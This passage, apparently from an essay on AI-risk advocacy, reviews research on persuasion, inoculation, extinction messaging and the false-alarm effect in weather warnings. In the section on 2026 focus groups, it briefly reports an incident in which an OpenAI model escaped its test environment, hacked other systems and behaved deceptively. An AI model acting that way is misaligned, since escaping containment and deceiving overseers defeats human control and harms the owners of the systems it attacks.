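People can hold the same opinion with very different degrees of confidence. Psychologists call this confidence attitude certainty. People who are more certain of a view are more likely to act on it and to resist later attempts to change it.

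In experiments that Tormala and Petty published in 2002, participants argued against a message they disagreed with. Some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. Their opinions afterwards were about the same, but only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain. Certainty also rose only when people noticed that they had resisted. In 2004 the same researchers found that arguing against a message raised certainty only when the message came from an expert source, and only among people who had thought about it carefully.

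*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) followed up this work with 241 American students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients. All of them read the same case against it, but half were led to expect the strongest arguments for that side and half the weakest. After they wrote down their thoughts, a computer gave them an invented score, telling some that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had strongly supported their own view. Among students who believed they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 out of 9 if they thought the arguments were strong and 6.1 if they thought them weak. Among those who believed they had supported their own view, the perceived strength of the arguments made no difference. A further experiment with 287 participants and a different topic found the same pattern. Neither experiment included a group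 that read no message, so the gap could mean that refuting a strong argument raises certainty, that refuting a weak one lowers it, or both.

These results imply nearly the opposite of the worry about weak arguments. A sceptical official should become surer of his view after hearing a respected scientist make what the official considers the best case for AI safety and deciding that he has an answer to it, but not after dismissing a weak warning from someone he has never heard of.

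A strong case from an expert persuades more people, but those who resist it become more certain of their views. Whether an advocate should use her best arguments and witnesses in a fight she expects to lose therefore depends on how many listeners she would persuade and how much harder the rest would be to persuade later. These experiments measured only the second effect.

### When weak evidence lowers belief

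A weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less, even without making anyone more certain. The psychologists Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman called this the weak-evidence effect. In an example from Brown University's announcement of their findings (2011), people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who had not, although others who saw only the sentence about the bill rated it as evidence in favour.

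The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the five experiments, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true, such as the Republicans retaking the House in 2010. People who had read mildly favourable evidence, such as an endorsement for a Republican in a close race, were less willing to bet than people who had read none. Sloman's explanation was that people given one cause think only about that cause, while people given no evidence come up with their own reasons, which are often better.

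Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, offer a different explanation, in which the listener may be reasoning sensibly. They tested it with a game. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant who wants the judge to answer "longer" can see all the sticks and is allowed to show the judge one. She shows a six-inch stick.

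Taken at face value, her six-inch stick slightly favours "longer". If every length is equally likely, the other four sticks should average five inches, and all five about 5.2. But if the judge assumes that she has shown her longest stick, the other four must be six inches or shorter. They then average roughly 3.5 inches and the whole set about four, so the same stick favours "shorter".

The results largely fit this reasoning. Of the 723 participants who completed the game, 67% had said beforehand that a contestant would reveal her strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others' average stayed at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations but did not control them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

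The psychologist Ulrike Hahn has given a related account of faint praise, such as a reference that lowers our opinion of someone by mentioning only their punctuality and good manners. The inference works only if the referee would have known of anything better. By the same logic, a poor argument from a leading AI researcher should do more damage than one from a newcomer, because listeners expect the researcher to know the best arguments.

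This helps explain why it matters which argument advocates open with. When later evidence weakened Leicht's example of AI-assisted pathogen design, listeners who assumed that advocates had led with their best argument could reasonably have trusted the others less too. Samin worried about advocates opening with nearer dangers and raising extinction later. That tactic carries the same risk unless they explain why they are starting there.

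But a weak argument can lower a belief without making it harder to raise again. If a listener is unmoved because he infers that no better argument exists, a better argument should correct him. In the stick game, a contestant who later revealed a nine-inch stick would disprove the assumption that her longest was six inches. The experiment did not test this, because each contestant could reveal only one stick. Still, if this explanation is right, the damage from a weak opening argument is largely reversible, while a hardened attitude would be much harder to undo.

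### From the laboratory to AI policy

Inoculation in its original form protects a belief people already hold. Many people AI safety advocates wanted to reach had no settled view. Most voters already leaned towards safety rules, so there was little opposition that inoculation could strengthen. The theory fits people who already distrusted regulation or thought AI should develop the way other software had.

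Forewarning affects people differently when they care little about a subject. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined earlier experiments in which people were warned that someone would try to persuade them. People strengthened their own view and resisted when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences. On topics that mattered less to them, the warning moved them towards agreement before they heard the appeal, but they tended to resist once they heard it.

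Refuted arguments may also affect people who start out undecided or on the advocates' side. Ivanov, Rains and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Simple Inoculation*, tested inoculation messages on audiences with neutral or opposing attitudes. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, report that such messages shifted people towards the view they promoted and then helped protect the shift. But in an experiment with 540 unvaccinated American adults, messages that refuted specific false claims about Covid-19 vaccines protected only those who already viewed the vaccines favourably. If the shift reported by Compton, Ivanov and Hester also occurs with AI, a good rebuttal could turn undecided people against regulation and then keep them there.

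Inoculation can also help advocates. A voter who already favours testing AI models, and who hears the industry's objections along with convincing answers, should be harder for the industry to win over next time. A public fight over a bill may therefore make people on both sides harder to persuade. Its net effect depends on how many people start on each side and whose answers they hear.

In these experiments the researchers usually wrote the refutations, whereas in politics a bill's opponents write most of them. In the 1961 experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis had some participants write refutations and others read them, and both methods worked about equally well. But the participants who wrote refutations had been asked to. A voter who half-hears a poor argument about AI on the radio is unlikely to come up with a refutation, while a legislator who has to explain a vote against a bill may well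 write one or borrow one from a lobbyist.

Time is a larger obstacle to applying these results, because the experiments covered days or weeks and the next serious bill may come years after the first. Banas and Rains found that resistance declined after about two weeks. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured the decline more closely in five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). One experiment used a text refuting a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. The text's effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after twenty-nine. The effect of a game that taught people to recognise manipulation was no longer statistically significant after nine days.

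An experiment on restricting the marketing of sugary drinks to young people more closely resembled a political debate over a bill. A message directed against the policy's opponents protected public support from their arguments immediately, but not a week later.

Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of inoculation lasted about as long as people remembered the refutation, and that their motivation to resist mattered less. Reading the text a second time improved people's memory of it without making them more motivated. This suggests how resistance could survive for years in politics, where trade associations, newspaper columnists and hostile colleagues can keep repeating the refutation. It also means that resistance fades sooner when opponents disband after a victory than when they stay active.

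None of these experiments tested legislators; the participants were mostly students and members of the public. Legislators have staff, hear from both sides and need reasons for their votes, which should make them less prone to the narrow thinking that Sloman described. He and Fernbach noted that people in roles such as juror or investor often weigh several pieces of evidence. But careful thought was also a condition for the rise in certainty that Tormala and Petty found, so a diligent sceptic on a committee may come away more certain than an inattentive voter would. Some legislators will also refuse to change position because they have already voted, which is another consequence of failure but is separate from inoculation.

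All these experiments tested resistance to a stronger message, and that resistance may not carry over to events. An advocate who waits until the danger is visible may have an accident to point to as well as a better argument. Inoculation is therefore most relevant to a second attempt before any serious accident, when advocates must again rely on argument.

### Rebuttal as the source of resistance

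These experiments give little support to the claim that a weak argument alone makes people harder to persuade. Weak evidence can lower belief, but none of them showed that it blocked a stronger argument later. People who thought they had resisted weak arguments became no more certain. The experiments that did find resistance to a later, stronger message paired the weak arguments with refutations. It remains plausible that a failed attempt can harden people who already lean against it, if its opponents answer it convincingly and keep the answer in circulation.

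The break-even formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose every legislator had heard the rebuttal, and a later bill's chance of passing fell by the same proportion as persuasion did in the Dutch experiment. A 40% chance would fall to about 25%. That 15-point drop is more than twice the break-even limit for an attempt with a 10% chance of passing now, but well within the limit for one with a 30% chance. If somewhat more than half of the effect faded before the next bill, even the 10% attempt would be worth making. The climate text's effect shrank by about a quarter between day 8 and day 29, but these experiments don't show how much would remain after two years.

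The narrower claim also predicts that a failed bill should do the most damage when it was serious, prominent experts supported it, and well-known critics publicly rebutted it. A badly argued bill that dies in committee before anyone attacks it should leave almost no resistance. SB 1047 was closer to the first kind. If its critics made anyone more resistant, the effect should be strongest among legislators who followed the debate and already had doubts, and weak among those who knew only that a bill had failed.

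## Experiments on messages about human extinction from AI

The inoculation experiments tested beliefs about subjects such as antibiotics, education and the climate. Other researchers have tested messages about AI. Two large tests found that people respond less to warnings of human extinction than to warnings about nearer harms, but this is not evidence that talk of extinction drives people away.

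A message may disappoint by persuading people less than another message would, by having no effect, or by pushing people away from what its author wanted. Only the last is backlash. Suppose 20% of people who read nothing would sign a petition for AI regulation, and 30% would sign after reading about job losses. The table shows three invented results for a message about extinction.

| Effect of the extinction message | Sign after reading nothing | Sign after reading about jobs | Sign after reading about extinction |
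|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the jobs message | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| None | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Backlash | 20% | 30% | 15% |

The jobs message does better in every row, so a researcher who tests only the two messages can't tell which row applies without a control group that reads neither. Which row applies matters to an advocate deciding whether to speak early, because a weak message wastes some of a campaign's effort, while backlash leaves the next campaign with fewer supporters than if nobody had spoken.

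### Comparisons with people who read nothing

The best evidence on backlash comes from a study designed to test a different claim, often made by critics of extinction warnings, that the warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

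Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

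People who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, which is the direction an advocate would want. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. When the third experiment asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

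The results on immediate harms were less clear. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. In all conditions, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, accepts that these results count against the idea that extinction warnings distract individual readers from immediate harms, but adds that they don't settle whether the warnings take up the funding and attention of institutions.

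The main gap in the evidence on backlash is that the article's main text gives results only for beliefs about risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, whether they would sign one, and what they thought of AI policies. A person can come to think catastrophe is more likely and still dislike the people warning of it, or the law they propose. Belief in the danger could also have fallen among a minority of readers even though the average rose. Still, the slight average rise is evidence against the claim that extinction messages make the public believe in the danger less.

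### Rankings of one message against another

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The team shares the safety movement's concern about extinction and wanted to find out what campaigners should talk about.

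The study used maximum difference scaling, also called best-worst choice. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The method suits a campaigner who has to pick a slogan, because it makes people choose between messages. When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to all of them.

The same feature prevents the method from detecting backlash. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst. Every question adds one best and one worst, so the scores average zero if each message appears equally often. Someone who would be moved by all 18 messages and someone who would be annoyed by all 18 can give identical answers. A score below zero means that people found other messages more compelling, not that the message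 made anyone less willing to act.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence can shift a ranking. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

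Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk fails to mobilise the general public, but their data support only the narrower claim that it mobilises people less than the alternatives. Even this claim relies on what people said would move them. The focus groups also give reason for caution about the theme that did best, because people worried a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but seldom saw this as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

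Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On its 100-point mobilisation index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

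The lab had described its plan in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. It planned to compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk across eight conditions, with outcomes that included signing a petition and joining a campaign group. The proposal does not mention a control group that would read nothing. Without that comparison, a score of 14 shows that extinction came far behind environmental harm, but not whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act. The petition figure has the same limitation, since some people would have signed anyway. The proposal asked for $52,750 and listed recent donors to the lab, including the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

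Jobs ranked first in the American survey but well behind environmental harms in the British one, perhaps partly because the American survey had no environmental message. Both surveys ranked extinction low, even though they used different methods in different countries. This is fairly good evidence that a group seeking petition signatures or town hall attendance should lead with another message, but it is not evidence that earlier extinction campaigns put people off.

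### Death, distance and fear

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people respond poorly to extinction messages. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they play down or reject the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. Finally, they find it harder to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

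Poor intuition about growth and a lack of personal connection would make a message weak. Only terror management theory predicts something like backlash, because it implies that frightened listeners cling harder to what they already believed. The paper suggests that most people will actively dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But the message test did not measure whether anyone thought about death or responded defensively. In the Zurich experiments, catastrophic headlines raised readers' belief in the danger relative to a control group, though five headlines may have been too mild to make anyone think about dying. Prior beliefs also matter, since someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend that view by becoming more hostile to AI.

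The paper discusses an awkward case for the theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy although its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the film's audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people had lived through the Second World War. That reply is plausible, but it explains the film's influence by the audience's familiarity with mass death. If this is right, people can take in a message about mass death when they can picture it, and fear of death is not the main obstacle.

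A separate experiment had a similar result. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of the stories it tested was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from real news reports. Readers can evidently find a story compelling even when the danger is hypothetical and involves death, although one victim is a long way from extinction. If Leicht is right that listeners forget a warning's hedges, the story that does best in a single test could also do the most damage to its author's credibility two years later, and a test that ends the same day can't detect that.

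Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer. In *Appealing to fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat and recommend a way to avoid it. They covered 127 articles and more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' announcement of the findings, *There is something to fear* (2015). They concluded that fear appeals improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour in nearly all circumstances, and found none in which the messages backfire.

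This is the strongest general evidence against the idea that frightening people is counterproductive, but it has a weakness much like that of the rankings. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, explained in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared groups that saw more frightening material with groups that saw less, and not necessarily frightened people with unfrightened ones. The finding that more fear works better than less is therefore only indirect evidence about how a frightening message compares with no message.

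Researchers also still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think such appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. At least one appears to have backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts that when Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to make the danger of going unvaccinated more vivid, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism rose. More often, concern does not lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

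Extinction messages may rank so low because they lack some of the features that make fear appeals effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had larger effects when they described a severe danger to which the audience was highly susceptible, told people that they could do something about it, and asked for a single action instead of a lasting change of habits. A warning about extinction describes a severe danger, but no voter can stop a company from training a model the way a parent can have a child vaccinated in an afternoon. Advocates can partly fix this by asking people to phone a senator about a particular bill, which is a single action.

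If the bill fails, the next request may be less convincing, because the people who phoned have seen that calling didn't work. This effect would be separate from any loss of trust in the warning, and it could affect campaigns about jobs or children just as much. None of these studies followed people through a defeat, so they can't show whether this happens.

### A friendly audience, and some experts

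Soares presented the starkest version of the message to a live audience in March 2026, when he spoke at Harvard about his book. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and the end (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so Soares helped measure his own effect on the audience.

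About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Their confidence in their answers also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. If the research on attitude certainty applies here, their new opinions should last longer as a result. Of ten people who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

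Those two experts are the closest this survey comes to a group that a warning pushed away, but they are far too few to show an effect. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time by chance. Kestin had also raised serious counterarguments on stage, such as the possibility that training on human writing makes language models easier to align with human values. The two experts may have been persuaded by those arguments rather than put off by the warning.

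The rise among newcomers needs similar caution. There was no control group, and the audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the figures overstate its effect. Still, the survey shows that a blunt extinction message can win over some interested people in an hour, which counts against the idea that it puts nearly everyone off.

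Other tests without a control group fit the same pattern. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people were judging their own change of mind just after reading something meant to change it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts articles about safety, including an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading about the danger may do little to change specialists' minds, but there is no good evidence here that it makes them more resistant.

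### When an incident replaces a forecast

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups that came closer to testing the difference between an early warning and a late one. It played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen. Its memo, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not give the number of participants or the source of funding.

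In the July round, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that catastrophic risks stopped sounding like fearmongering.

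The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Because the groups were small and several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

If the main finding holds, it supports one part of the case for waiting. It suggests that in the break-even formula r, the chance that an attempt succeeds after a visible incident, is well above p, the chance that it succeeds before one. The finding is not evidence about d, the damage a failed early attempt does, because the memo does not say that anyone in the August groups had heard the July script. The first round also suggests that advocates may be able to pass some laws without convincing people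 that AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants supported all six proposed policies, including federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Why some people reject the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an early survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked new respondents to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed this time, some of whom gave more than one.

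| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Disagreeing with a statement does not necessarily mean becoming less supportive of its cause. Many of these people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and someone may reject that comparison but still become more worried about AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other great threats could provoke backlash, but says its data do not show this happening. It did not ask the same people for their opinions before and after they read the statement.

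People's reasons for rejecting the warning suggest who might listen to a later attempt. Those who say that AI is not dangerous yet reject the warning's timing, and a serious accident would be direct evidence against their view. Many who put climate change first could also change their minds if AI seemed more urgent. People who believe that a machine can only do what its programmers tell it would need a different argument, and a report of a model escaping its test environment may be a good one.

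One respondent recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and added, "here we are 39 years later". Leicht fears this reaction, but it appeared in only one survey comment, and more comments fell into the science fiction category.

### A test with two warnings

None of these studies gave people an early extinction message and then a stronger one later. Hoes and Gilardi could have come close by bringing participants from their first experiment, in February, back for their third, in June. They excluded earlier participants instead, which was sensible for the question they were asking.

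A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read a warning about extinction. Another would read the same warning and then learn that it had failed, for instance because critics had rebutted it and a legislature had rejected the bill it supported. The third would read an unrelated article. Six months later, half of each group would read a stronger case based on a real incident, and the other half something unrelated. Everyone would then say whether they supported a particular bill and how much they trusted its advocates. They could also sign a real petition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) showed that this is practical on a large scale, since their experiment on AI and jobs recorded Change.org signatures among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

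The most important comparison is between people who read the stronger case after a failed warning and people who read it with no earlier warning. If 55% of the first group and 60% of the second support the bill, the failed warning lowered support by five points. Looking only at how much the stronger case changed support in each group would be misleading. Suppose the early warning raised support from 40% to 50%, and the stronger case then raised it to 60% in both groups. The stronger case would have added ten points among people who had read the early warning and twenty among the rest, even though the early warning did no harm.

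The delay between stages matters because backlash can fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal-rights protests reduced support for changing how society treats animals in the short term, but the lab's other research suggested that the initial backlash did not last. Researchers could measure how much of the first message's effect remained by testing people who read nothing relevant at the second stage.

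To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of the six groups to finish the study, or roughly 9,000 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, but a six-month gap would mean starting with more than 9,000. The researchers would also have to check whether people who disliked the first message were less likely to return, since losing them would hide the damage.

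With a still larger sample, researchers could attribute the stronger case to the advocates who gave the first warning for half of its readers and to an unfamiliar group for the other half. If the unfamiliar group persuaded people who had seen the first warning fail as well as it persuaded people who hadn't, the damage would be to the first advocates' reputation. If it was less persuasive to those who had seen the warning fail, the failure would have hurt the argument itself.

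## False alarms and the credibility of later warnings

Researchers use the term "false-alarm effect" when people respond less to a warning because nothing followed earlier ones. Nobody has run an experiment to test for this effect with AI warnings, but weather forecasters come close to running one every year.

### Tornado warnings

Forecasters track their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that aren't followed by the predicted event. For American tornado warnings, it is about three in four.

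Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms across the United States with tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where this share was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter had data only on casualties, not on who took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that the analysis did not account for.

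Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within a month of a tornado or a false alarm and asked what they had done in response. If a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

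The residents had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings had been false. Residents' impressions of how common false alarms were also did not predict whether they acted. The false alarms seem to have changed people's behaviour without their noticing how many there had been, and Trainor and colleagues could not explain how.

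A larger survey found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, people thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were no less likely to say they had acted on a warning. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say so, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. One possible reason is that people who take shelter at every warning notice more false alarms than people who don't.

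Some of the conflict in this literature therefore comes from treating the actual and perceived false-alarm ratios as the same thing. People's estimates of how often warnings are wrong are almost no guide to how often they are wrong. But the two surveys also disagree about the actual ratio. Lim and colleagues calculated it roughly, from only about a dozen warnings per county, and asked about past tornadoes in general rather than one in the previous month. Their finding weakens the case for a false-alarm effect but doesn't disprove it.

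### Stating the probability

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places, because researchers can randomly assign people to experience false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students, but the chance of frost at which it recommended salting varied between groups.

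| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Total cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Students whose computer gave the most false alarms trusted and followed it less than students in the 20% group did. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference, which may be why Lim and colleagues list the same experiment among those that found no effect. Students whose computer warned least often, missing 11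 of the 18 frosts, followed its advice least.

Some students also saw the probability of frost next to the advice. Seeing it improved their decisions and increased their willingness to follow the computer more than reducing false alarms did.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that the value of a stated probability depends on what the listener would otherwise do. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Flat advice, given without a probability, was better at keeping them to the choice that made sense without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Bolton and Katok argue that flat advice to change course loses more credibility when it is wrong because it sounds certain. Giving both advice and a probability captured most of the benefit of each, whereas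 explaining at the start how the advice was worked out did little. AI safety advocates nearly always ask legislators to depart from what they would otherwise do, so this result favours stating the odds.

Stating a probability does less to protect a warner's credibility if the probability is wrong. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave British adults forecasts for nine imaginary seasons. One group's forecasts often put the chance of extreme weather at 60 to 85% when it was really 15 to 40%, so nearly half of its seasons brought a false alarm. In the tenth season everyone's forecast was accurate. People who had experienced the false alarms offered less for protection when a warning came, but the probability in the new forecast affected their offers much more.

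Failing to warn people can also damage credibility. Participants whose forecasts had often failed to warn them paid more for protection in the tenth season, whether or not they received a warning, so they were no longer reassured when no warning came. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

The experiments suggest that false alarms do some harm, but that a warner can offset much of it by explaining the odds. Two short summaries of this field that seem to contradict each other could therefore both be right. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings of hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that people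 generally keep responding if they understand the basis for the warning.

### Where AI differs from the weather

A weather service regains trust after false alarms because about a quarter of its tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, and people in the county hear about those tornadoes. Someone who warns that AI may cause human extinction cannot be proved right in time to benefit from it, so her credibility depends on smaller events that are evidence of the same risk.

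The precautions differ too. Sheltering takes a family half an hour, and people in the southeastern survey reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm and no more anger. A law that turned out to be unnecessary would have cost companies money for years, and they would probably not feel grateful.

People may also doubt the motives of those who warn them. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% described a warning that shouldn't have been issued, and a few thought forecasters had lied to them. People are probably more likely to think this way about campaigners who want a law passed than about a public weather service.

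### Three warnings about AI

*GPT-2.* In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had warned of ordinary misuse rather than catastrophe, but critics remember it as declaring a weak text generator too dangerous to release. Judged on GPT-2 alone, the warning is the closest of the three cases to a false alarm, although the precaution required only a short delay and the concern applied better to later models.

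In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Six months later the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a mock attack with a language model did no measurably better than teams with only the internet. According to Leicht, advocates lost their credibility because of evidence like this.

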